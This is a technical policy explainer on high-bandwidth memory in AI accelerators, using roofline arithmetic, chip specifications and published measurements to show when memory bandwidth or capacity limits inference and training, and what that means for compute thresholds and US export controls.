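# Limiting AI by memory: memory bandwidth and high-bandwidth memory as units beside raw compute

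## How AI chips use memory, and how AI compute is limited today

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips, the standard kind of working memory, stacked vertically and mounted beside a processor so that data can move between the two very fast. Nearly all the leading AI chips in data centers use it. Governments that regulate AI by its computing power have mostly counted arithmetic operations, either the total used to train a model or the number a chip can do per second. Governments added memory to the rules later, chiefly through the US export controls of December 2024. How much weight the rules should give memory depends on what these chips spend their time doing.

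### A processor and its memory

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation, such as an NVIDIA data-center GPU or a Google TPU. It mostly multiplies and adds huge quantities of numbers. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOPs it can do per second, written FLOP/s. NVIDIA's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do about a thousand trillion per second. But the processor itself can hold only tens of megabytes of data. The rest sits in memory next to the processor, which has to fetch the data before it can calculate with it.

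That memory has a capacity, which is how much data it can hold, and a bandwidth, which is how much data can move in or out of it each second. The Vera CPU, the general-purpose processor on some of NVIDIA's newest server boards, has 1.5 terabytes (TB) of memory that it can read at 1.2 TB a second, according to NVIDIA's page for those boards. The company's newest accelerator, the Rubin GPU, has 288 gigabytes (GB) that it can read at 19.2 TB a second, according to NVIDIA's specifications for the Vera Rubin rack. The CPU therefore has about five times as much memory, but takes 1.25 seconds to read all of it once, compared with 0.015 seconds for the GPU.

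Fetching data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review, Patel and Singh (2026) put one 64-bit fetch from memory outside the processor at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Those figures are for ordinary DRAM and an older generation of chips. HBM uses less energy per fetch, but still far more than arithmetic does.

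### How a stack of HBM is built

The manufacturer stacks between four and sixteen DRAM dies, which are thin rectangles of silicon that store the bits. Metal-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias, connect each die to the next. A base die at the bottom manages the traffic between the dies above it and the rest of the system. The finished unit, called a stack, is roughly the size of a fingernail.

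A packaging plant then mounts several stacks around a processor on an interposer, a flat slab of silicon printed with very fine wiring, to form a single package. Thousands of microscopic solder bumps connect the parts, as Embedded Design Blog's *High Bandwidth Memory 4 (HBM4)* (2026) describes. The B200, an NVIDIA accelerator from the generation before Rubin, carries eight stacks of 24 GB each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*. The stacks and packages are hard to make in volume. Patel and Singh cite an analysis in which the International Energy Agency found a shortage of HBM from 2025 and expected it to last at least until the end of 2027.

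A stack's capacity is the number of dies times the capacity of each die. With 3 GB dies, a stack of eight holds 24 GB and a stack of twelve holds 36 GB.

Bandwidth is the number of data wires times the bits per second that each wire carries. On a circuit board, the wires between memory and processor run for centimeters and take up a lot of space, so there can't be many. Designers who want more bandwidth have to drive each wire faster, which takes power and makes errors harder to avoid. On an interposer, the wires are a few millimeters long and extremely thin, so there is room for thousands. A standard DDR5 server memory module has 64 data wires and delivers 51 GB/s at 6.4 gigabits (Gb) a second per wire. A stack of HBM3 running at the same speed per wire has 1,024 data wires and delivers 819 GB/s.

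Graphics memory, or GDDR, takes the opposite approach to HBM, using fewer wires and running each one faster. When NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a cheaper companion chip designed around GDDR7, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis expected it to have 512 wires running at 32 Gb/s, for a total of about 2 TB/s. They compared this with 20.5 TB/s for the main Rubin chip, whose HBM runs at 10 Gb/s per wire, which implies about 16,000 wires. Rubin CPX would therefore have about a tenth of the main chip's memory bandwidth, even with each wire running more than three times as fast. GDDR's advantage is its price. SemiAnalysis estimated that switching from HBM to GDDR7 cut the cost per gigabyte by more than half.

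| Generation | Data wires per stack | Speed per wire | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2 Gb/s | 256 GB/s | up to 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 Gb/s | 410–460 GB/s | 16 GB |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 16–24 GB |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2–9.8 Gb/s | about 1,200 GB/s | 24–36 GB |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s | 2,000 GB/s | up to 64 GB |

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published HBM4 in April 2025. The bandwidth in the last row comes from JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire. The capacity comes from Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost* and assumes sixteen 4 GB dies. The HBM3E row follows a design guide from the engineering-software firm Siemens (2026). For four generations, nearly all the gain in bandwidth came from faster wires. HBM4 instead doubled the number of wires, which allowed each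 to run a little slower than in HBM3E.

However, memory parts can run faster than the standard specifies. Siemens lists HBM4 parts at up to 12.8 Gb/s per wire, which would give one stack 3.3 TB/s of bandwidth.

### The chips themselves

Most of NVIDIA's headline speeds assume "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half the numbers in a calculation because the developer has set them to zero. Few developers can use it fully. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its own cluster, states that the ordinary, "dense" speed is half as high. Chips also handle numbers faster when each number takes up fewer bits. The table below gives dense speeds for two common number lengths, in trillions of FLOP/s.

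| Chip | Speed, 16-bit | Speed, 8-bit | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 1,979 | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB |
| H200 | 990 | 1,979 | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 8 TB/s | 180 GB |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 19.2 TB/s | 288 GB |

The first two rows come from NVIDIA's pages for the H100 and H200 and describe the versions that plug directly into a server board. The B200's memory figures are one-eighth of what NVIDIA lists for a server with eight of them. Its 8-bit speed is one-sixteenth of the listed speed, because NVIDIA's figure assumes sparsity, which doubles it. Eight stacks of 24 GB would make 192 GB, so NVIDIA presumably holds the 12 GB missing from the table in reserve. Rubin is the newest generation on the market. NVIDIA announced on November 17, 2026 that the rack built around it had shipped.

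NVIDIA has repeatedly changed its bandwidth target for Rubin. It first advertised 13 TB/s, then raised the target to 22 TB/s to catch up with a rival chip from AMD, asking its memory suppliers for wires much faster than the JEDEC standard. SemiAnalysis doubted that the suppliers could deliver them and expected early units to reach closer to 20 TB/s. At the end of October 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that the company had quietly edited its specifications. A Hungarian report, PCW Plus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, gave the new figure as 19.2 TB/s, with arithmetic speed unchanged. The cut was larger for the smaller eight-chip server, to 130 TB/s in total, or about 16 TB/s per chip. Anyone who writes a bandwidth figure into a rule will have to specify which product it applies to,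 and as of what date.

Whether memory bandwidth has kept up with arithmetic speed depends on how many bits each number uses. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose less than sixfold, while speed rose almost ninefold for 8-bit arithmetic but only fourfold for 16-bit. Memory capacity grew least, by a factor of 3.6.

### What a language model keeps in memory

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released for anyone to download, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 GB, which is too much for the memory of one H100 and leaves only 1 GB free on an H200.

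Some models use only part of their weights at a time. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). The amount of arithmetic depends on the weights used, but memory has to hold all 46.7 billion because any of them could be used for the next token.

Language models process text as tokens, which are typically short words or fragments of longer ones. Running a trained model to answer a request, called inference, has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic per byte moved, and the processor's speed usually limits how fast this phase runs. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights from memory again for each new token. With a single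 user, it uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic circuits are idle for most of decode.

Operators soften this by handling many users' requests together, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. What the users can't share in this way is the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), the stored record of earlier tokens that the model rereads for each new token it writes. Without it the chip would have to process the entire conversation afresh at every step. The cache grows with every token. Patel and Singh give a formula for its size:

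KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes each number takes. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, which makes about 330 kilobytes per token. One user's conversation takes 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 43 GB at 128,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. Older designs needed much more memory per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could not accept a text that long, but by the same formula its cache would have taken 618 GB, well above the 350 GB of its weights.

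### Two ways of counting operations

Laws aimed at AI developers set thresholds in total training FLOP. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

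A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token of training text. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is somewhat below the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the Californian threshold of 10^26. A developer with 8,000 H100s would need about five weeks to reach the European threshold if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

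Export controls work on hardware, and here the count is of a chip's arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency of the US Commerce Department that writes these controls, scores chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do in a second. Manufacturers already count each step as two operations, so the score is in practice the dense speed on the specification sheet multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100 at 8 bits, that is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits the speed halves and the length doubles, so the score is the same. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Rubin scores 140,000. A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under the strictest heading and needs a license for export to China,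 among other places. The A100, the H100's predecessor, is just above that threshold at 4,992.

The first version of this rule, from October 2022, had a second condition on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. This condition expressly excluded traffic to and from memory. NVIDIA responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links but almost the same arithmetic performance, and a year later BIS dropped the condition. A newer test, which also measures arithmetic, divides TPP by the area of the chip. This stops a buyer from assembling the same power out of many small chips.

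The H100 and H200 have identical arithmetic performance, so both have a TPP of 15,832. But the H200 has 43 percent more memory bandwidth and 76 percent more memory capacity, and in NVIDIA's own preliminary test it ran Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, 1.9 times as fast. Much of that speedup came from the extra capacity, which let the H200 serve 32 requests at a time, compared with 8 on the H100. TPP does not capture any of these differences. A model's training compute total also stays the same after the model goes into service, however many chips run it and however many tokens they generate. The question for a regulator who already counts operations is how much else the count misses, and whether a limit on memory would catch it.

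## Calculating when memory bandwidth limits inference

A chip running a language model fetches numbers from memory while calculating with those it has already fetched. The slower of these two jobs limits the chip's speed and leaves the circuits for the other partly idle. Which job is slower depends on the chip, the model and how many users share them, but anyone with a specification sheet can work it out in a few lines of arithmetic.

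### The roofline rule

The standard method comes from *Roofline* (2008), by Williams, Waterman and Patterson, and it consists of one formula:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a workload performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. (Williams and colleagues preferred "operational intensity", but most AI engineers use the older term.) Suppose a chip can read 1 TB a second and the workload performs 10 operations per byte. The memory supplies enough data for 10 trillion operations a second, so a processor capable of 100 trillion will sit idle nine-tenths of the time.

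The two limits are equal at the chip's break-even intensity, which is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. Engineers call this the ridge point because, on a graph of speed against intensity, the formula looks like a sloping roof that flattens there. Work below this intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed it up, while work above it is compute-bound and doesn't benefit from faster memory.

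One of the original examples compares two AMD server processors. The newer one had slightly more than four times the older one's peak arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth, because both had to fit the same socket. The break-even intensity rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte, so a program that did only one operation per byte ran no faster on the newer processor.

AI chips have far higher break-even intensities. Dividing the speeds by the bandwidths given earlier produces these figures, in operations per byte:

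| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 295 | 591 |
| H200 | 206 | 412 |
| B200 | 281 | 563 |
| Rubin | 208 | 911 |

Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing. Since the H100, the gap has grown for 8-bit arithmetic but shrunk for 16-bit.

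### Why prefill and decode differ so much

In single-user decode, the chip performs only two operations on each weight it fetches. It can't process several tokens at once because each new token depends on the one before, and it can't keep the weights inside the processor because they are about a thousand times too big. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is 1 operation per byte, or 2 with 8-bit weights. An H200 needs 206 operations per byte at 16 bits and 412 at 8 bits to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, so in both cases single-user decode can use at most half a percent of the chip's arithmetic speed.

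Reading the KV cache allows only slightly more operations per byte. In Llama 3 70B, each cached number serves eight "query heads", the parts of the model that look up earlier tokens. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts this at 8 operations per byte with a 16-bit cache. Older models without this sharing perform 1 operation per byte.

In prefill, the chip uses each fetched weight for every token in the prompt, so the intensity is the single-token figure multiplied by the prompt length. A 1,000-token prompt gives roughly 1,000 operations per byte at 16 bits, though the true figure is somewhat lower because the chip also has to move intermediate results. *Sangam* (Kiyawat, Fan and colleagues, 2025) calculates 683 to 799 operations per byte for the weight multiplications in Llama 2 7B when it reads 1,024 prompt tokens together, and 8 for the same model in decode with eight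 users.

That last figure is eight times the single-user one because eight sequences share each fetched weight. (A sequence is one user's prompt and answer so far, and the number that the chip handles together is the batch size.) Ignoring the cache for the moment, the batch size at which decode stops being memory-bound is:

break-even batch = break-even intensity × bytes per weight ÷ 2

For an H200 this comes to 206 sequences at either 16 or 8 bits, since 8-bit weights take half the bytes but the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. For an H100 it is 295, and Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* gives the same figure. Rubin needs 208 sequences at 16 bits but 456 at 8 bits, because it does 8-bit arithmetic much more than twice as fast as 16-bit.

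### A worked example

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model with the shape of Llama 3 70B, stored at 8 bits each, take up 70 GB of the 141 GB of memory on one H200. The key-value cache, stored at 16 bits, takes 0.33 MB per token, or 2.7 GB for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. The chip reads 4.8 TB a second from memory and does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

To write a token for one user, the chip must read the weights and that user's cache, a total of 72.7 GB, which takes 15.1 milliseconds (ms). The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations for the weights and 21 billion for the cache, takes 0.08 ms. The chip can therefore write at most 66 tokens a second, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) does the same calculation for an H100 without the cache and gets 21 ms and 48 tokens a second. Apart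 from the cache, the two results differ only by the ratio of the chips' bandwidths.

An operator would normally add users. The 71 GB left after the weights has room for 26 sequences of this length. (This count is slightly high because it ignores the space needed for intermediate results, which the formula in *ShuntServe* (2026), a system for serving models on mixed GPUs, also subtracts.) Each step now reads 139.8 GB and takes 29.1 ms, but it produces 26 tokens, so the total rises to about 890 tokens a second, more than thirteen times the single-user figure. The arithmetic takes 2.1 ms of the 29.1 ms, so the chip still uses only 7 percent of its arithmetic speed.

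The batch cannot grow to the break-even size of 206 because the cache for that many sequences would take up about 550 GB, nearly eight times the free space. Memory capacity therefore limits how far batching can make up for a lack of bandwidth.

More capacity would not fully solve the problem, because the chip also has to read all that cache. If an H200 had room for 206 sequences, each step would take 130 ms to read 623 GB, against 17 ms for the arithmetic. Singh proves that, as the batch grows, the intensity approaches a ceiling that depends on the model and the context length. In this example the ceiling is 60 operations per byte, below the chip's break-even of 412. Unlimited memory capacity at the same bandwidth would only double the output, to about 1,790 tokens a second, and leave 85 percent of the arithmetic speed unused.

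A regulator choosing what to cap can repeat the calculation with different chip specifications. Halving the H200's bandwidth would halve its output of 890 tokens a second, while halving its arithmetic speed would leave that output unchanged. Cutting its memory capacity by a quarter would leave room for 13 sequences and reduce output by a third, to about 600 tokens a second. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic speed. Reading an 8,192-token prompt takes about 0.6 seconds of arithmetic and 15 ms to fetch the weights, so halving the arithmetic speed would double the time and halving the bandwidth would make almost no difference.

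### How the context length changes the answer

The choice of 8,192 tokens matters a great deal. Here is the same model on the same chip, with the memory as full as it will go and all arithmetic counted at the 8-bit speed:

| Tokens per sequence | Sequences that fit | Tokens written per second | Arithmetic speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 433 | 14,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 216 | 7,400 | 53% |
| 8,192 | 26 | 890 | 7% |
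| 32,768 | 6 | 210 | 2% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 42 | 1% |

Decode is barely compute-bound at 500 tokens, roughly a page of text, and memory-bound again at 1,000. With long documents, the chip serves only a few people at once, or just one, and hardly uses its arithmetic circuits.

Long contexts also limit how much larger batches can help. Singh calculates that for a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, no batch size gets decode above 11.3 operations per byte, a twenty-fifth of what a B200 needs to make full use of its compute. However, the size of the cache per token depends on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B.

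### Impatient users and long answers

Each sequence added to a batch slightly delays every user's next token, so a latency target can limit the batch size well before the memory is full. In the example, a user alone on the chip gets 66 tokens a second, while each of 26 users gets 34. If the operator promises each user 50 tokens a second, each step can take at most 20 ms. In that time the chip can read 96 GB, which is enough for the weights and 9 sequences, and total output falls to about 460 tokens a second.

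This effect has a limit. An H200 can read its entire memory in 29 ms, so a target looser than that makes no difference to a memory-bound step, and memory capacity becomes the constraint. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), a study of how much throughput operators give up to keep people from waiting, reports that the arithmetic circuits are more than 90 percent idle during each decode step, even with a target of 100 ms per token.

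Reasoning models write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so the chip spends most of its time on decode. Suppose the example model gets a 200-token question and writes 8,000 tokens in reply, while the rest of the memory holds similar conversations at various stages. Reading the question takes about 15 ms of the chip's time, and writing the reply takes about 4.6 seconds.

The growing cache also slows generation. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this with Qwen3-14B on one A100, running 16 sequences with 256-token prompts to 16,384 tokens of output each. The chip generated 133 tokens a second in total with the full cache, and 411 when the software kept only 2,048 tokens of cache per sequence. That is a speedup of 3.1 times, but the bytes saved would account for only about 1.5 times. The rest presumably came from reducing software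 overhead that also grows with the cache.

### Models that use only some of their weights

Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral contain blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. With one user, the chip does less reading and less arithmetic because it skips the experts it doesn't need. Serving many users at once preserves the reduction in arithmetic but loses most of the reduction in reading, because different tokens need different experts.

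Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. If experts were chosen at random, a batch of 64 sequences would need 98 percent of the experts in each layer, and each expert would process an average of four tokens. The break-even batch for the expert weights is therefore sixteen times that of an ordinary "dense" model, or about 3,300 sequences on an H200. An H200 doesn't have enough memory for nearly that many conversations of normal length.

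This design has become common among leading models. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) observe in the Microsoft Research report *FengHuang* that models such as DeepSeek-V3 leave up to 95 percent of their weights unused for any one token. They calculate that operations per token, relative to the memory the model takes up, fell about tenfold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. On NVIDIA's hardware, operations per second per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200. On this evidence, a limit on memory would affect the newest large models more than the dense 70-billion-parameter model in the example.

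### Spreading a model over several chips

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which at 8 bits each would take five H200s to store, not counting the cache for users' requests. Large models therefore run on groups of chips, each holding a share of the weights and the cache.

Pooling chips frees memory because they can share one copy of the model's weights. Eight H200s running separate copies of the 70-billion-parameter model have room for 208 sequences of 8,192 tokens; sharing one copy, they have room for 394. In theory, this nearly doubles output per chip, from 890 to about 1,680 tokens a second, and raises the share of arithmetic speed in use to 14 percent, close to the ceiling that the cache imposes. A buyer can make up for small memories by pooling chips, but each extra chip adds only its own bandwidth.

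A single user could in principle gain even more, since eight chips reading their shares in parallel would need less than 2 ms per token. In practice the chips have to exchange results many times for every token. Ma and Patterson argue that the delay on these small messages matters more than the bandwidth of the links. Finn compared calculations like these with public benchmark results and found that systems fell further below the theoretical figure as more chips shared a model.

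### What happens on real chips

Most of the configurations Finn looked at reached between 20 and 50 percent of their theoretical performance. The formula gives an upper limit, but measurements are needed to determine whether memory is what keeps a system below it.

Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, tested four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights on a single H100, at batch sizes of up to 512. They found that throughput levels off in large batches because of memory, not because the chip runs out of arithmetic, as some engineers had assumed. For OPT-2.7B, a small model from Meta, 256 sequences gave only 34 times the throughput of one, 7,607 tokens a second compared with 225. At the largest batch that fit, the part of the program that reads the cache used 93 to 96 percent of the memory bandwidth and less than 4 percent of the chip's single-precision arithmetic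 speed. Averaged over all of decode, the chip used 48 to 77 percent of its bandwidth for reading, depending on the model.

Two features of this experiment favored the memory explanation. The H100 was an unusual version with 64 GB and about 1.6 TB/s, half the normal bandwidth, and the models were of an older type that does at most one operation per byte of cache. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) addressed the second problem by repeating the work on Mistral-7B and Granite-8B. In Mistral-7B, four query heads use each cached number. Reading the cache still saturated the bandwidth, while arithmetic stayed far below its limit.

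The 2025 experiments also show that either memory capacity or bandwidth can be the first limit. OPT-1.3B, the smallest model, reached almost its full throughput using 40 percent of the available cache space, so extra capacity would have increased throughput little. Llama-2-13B filled the memory while its throughput was still rising.

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues at KTH in Sweden, 2026) measured prefill and decode on an H100 with 94 GB of memory and 3.9 TB/s of bandwidth, running Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models at 16-bit precision. In the dense models, weight multiplications kept the processor 73 to 97 percent busy during prefill, but only 6.5 to 12.7 percent busy during decode with one to eight sequences.

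Even those low decode figures overstate the chip's useful work. An H100 multiplies in blocks of 64 rows, with one row for each sequence, so a batch of eight leaves seven-eighths of every block empty. With 32 sequences on Qwen3-14B, the standard utilization counter read about 72 percent, although half of each block was empty and the processor was still mostly waiting for memory. Anyone using a "GPU utilization" figure to judge how much useful work a data center is doing needs to know which counter it comes from.

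Slowing down part of a chip is a more direct way to find out what limits it. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) varied the clock speed of an H200's processor. A slower clock slowed prefill, but in decode with one sequence, memory limited the large multiplications at every clock speed.

Low use of arithmetic in decode is therefore no sign of careless engineering. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an identity that is handy for checking reported figures:

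share of arithmetic speed used ÷ share of bandwidth used = intensity of the work ÷ break-even intensity of the chip

In its example, 64 sequences produce about 11 operations per byte on an H20, a chip NVIDIA made for China. The H20's break-even intensity is 74 operations per byte. At 11, software that achieves 80 percent of the memory bandwidth, which is very good, uses 12 percent of the chip's arithmetic speed.

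The clearest exception is single-user decode, which theory treats as the purest case of a bandwidth limit. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed it for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on four NVIDIA chips. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a short context, the L4, a cheap chip with 0.3 TB/s of bandwidth, ran at 81 percent of the speed that its bandwidth allows. The H100 ran at 27 percent. It has eleven times the bandwidth of the L4 but was only about four times as fast.

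Part of the explanation is that the computer's ordinary processor has to launch hundreds of small programs on the GPU for each token, and on a fast chip the launches take longer than reading the weights. When Chen used a feature called CUDA Graphs to launch them all at once, the H100 sped up by 26 percent and the L4 by 3 percent. Commercial serving software already does this, and large models spend far longer reading weights per launch, so the result applies poorly to big data centers. It matters for robots and other devices that run a small model for a single user. For them, halving the bandwidth of a fast chip would reduce its speed by much less than half.

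### When decode is compute-bound and prefill is memory-bound

It is fair to describe decode as memory-bound at ordinary context lengths. Operators can escape this limit in several ways, most simply by serving many users with short contexts at once, as in the first row of the table above. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound*, a note on the firm's own benchmark, describes the same shift from decode limited by bandwidth when there are few simultaneous users toward the system's arithmetic limit when batches are large.

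Another way is to move the cache to separate chips. *OpWeave* (2026) describes a system in which some chips hold the cache and do the work that depends on it, while others hold only weights. The chips with the weights no longer need to reserve memory for conversations, so they can collect tokens from several groups of users until the batch is large enough to be compute-bound. The cache work remains memory-bound, but an operator could run it on chips chosen for their bandwidth.

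Operators can also use the idle arithmetic circuits for speculative decoding. A quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, so each fetched weight is used for several tokens of the same answer. Finn notes that this raises the intensity even when the batch can't grow.

Serving software can also process pieces of one user's prompt during the steps that write other users' answers. In the worked example, each step leaves 27 ms of arithmetic time unused, which is enough to read about 350 prompt tokens while the chip writes 26 new ones. If prompts are around fourteen times as long as answers, the chip can in theory use its arithmetic and its bandwidth fully at the same time. Summarizing reports might come close to that ratio, while a reasoning model working on a short question would fall far below it. Finn points out that the chip also has to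 reread parts of the cache for each piece of the prompt.

Prefill can be memory-bound when there are few new tokens to process. A prompt of under 206 tokens, processed alone on an H200, falls below the break-even point. More commonly, the prompt is long but the system has already processed most of it. In a continuing conversation, the software can keep the cache from earlier turns and process only the new message. Siavashi and colleagues tested an extreme case where at most 16 tokens of a 2,048-token prompt were new. Processor utilization during weight multiplications fell to between 8 and 11 percent, about the same as in decode. Utilization would be higher for a follow-up message of several hundred tokens.

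Mixture-of-experts models widen this exception. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes only a sixteenth of the prompt, so by the earlier arithmetic a prompt shorter than about 3,300 tokens leaves the experts memory-bound on an H200. Li and colleagues report that models with many unused weights have been pushing prefill toward being memory-bound. Siavashi and colleagues found that the expert multiplications kept the processor only 30 to 32 percent busy in prefill, but the figure hardly changed with the amount of text. Their largest batches gave each expert thousands of tokens, which should have been enough to avoid the bandwidth limit, so something else must have caused at least part of the shortfall.

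Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones, reached the arithmetic limit during prefill in the H200 measurements of *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*. Kiyawat and colleagues instead calculate 15 to 250 operations per byte for this step, which would make it memory-bound on an H100. The measurement is the better guide because their figures treat each multiplication as a separate task that writes its results to memory, while current software fuses these steps and keeps the intermediate results inside the processor. The same experiments found some memory-bound work in prefill, in newer designs such as Mamba2 that replace attention with a running summary of the text.

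The analysis above applies to models that generate one token at a time. Diffusion models, which generate many of today's images, produce the whole output at once and then refine it over several passes. Ma and Patterson list them as the one current trend in inference that increases only the need for arithmetic, so a limit on memory bandwidth would do little to slow them.

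## Calculating what memory limits in training

Memory bandwidth seldom limits the multiplication of large matrices, which makes up nearly all the arithmetic in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. People still often describe bandwidth as the bottleneck in training large models as well as in running them. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *FlashAttention* that memory accesses hold up most operations in transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. That is true of most kinds of operation, but those kinds do little of the arithmetic. Memory affects training more through its capacity, and through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model spends much of its time in decode.

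### Large matrix multiplications

Training text already exists, so, as in prefill, the chip can multiply each block of weights by thousands of tokens at once. Suppose it multiplies two square matrices with n rows and n columns of 16-bit numbers. The result has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications and n additions, so the total is 2n³ operations. At best, the chip reads both matrices once and writes the result once. That moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes, so:

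arithmetic intensity = 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3 operations per byte

An H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory, so this multiplication is compute-bound once n exceeds about 890. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives almost the same figure, 896, for 8-bit numbers.

Real matrices are rarely square. If a 16-bit multiplication has dimensions m, n and k, its intensity is 1 ÷ (1/m + 1/n + 1/k) operations per byte, and the smallest dimension matters most. For Falcon-180B (2023), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each chip multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 block of weights by 2,048 tokens at a time, which gives about 1,370 operations per byte. On an A100, the arithmetic takes 1 ms and the memory traffic about 0.1 ms, so compute is the limit. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language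 Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues) also classes the multiplications in training as generally compute-bound.

Mixture-of-experts models weaken this result, as they do in prefill. An expert that receives 256 tokens can't exceed 256 operations per byte, however large its matrices are, so it is memory-bound on an H100. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, in NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70 percent of the training time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but under 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Sorting tokens by expert took about 9 percent even after optimization. Some of the remaining time goes to memory traffic, and some to launching many small programs and waiting for other chips. A low percentage of peak speed in training therefore doesn't show that memory bandwidth is the cause.

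### How much memory training takes

Training requires the chips to store several more numbers for each weight than inference does. After every batch of text, the chips calculate a gradient, which tells them how changing each weight would affect the model's errors. Adam, a widely used rule for applying gradients, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up the bytes for standard mixed-precision training, which calculates with 16-bit numbers but keeps its long-term records in 32 bits:

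| Item | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Average of the gradient | 4 |
| Average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A model with one trillion weights needs 16 TB by this count. Dividing by the memory of one chip gives the smallest number of chips that could hold it all:

| Chip | Memory | Minimum number of chips |
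|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 200 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 114 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 89 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 56 |

The 16-byte figure is a convention that developers can deviate from. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training A.X K2 on 512 B200s over about 70 days, with the two averages kept in 16 bits but the gradients in 32. That makes 12 bytes per weight, plus the working copy.

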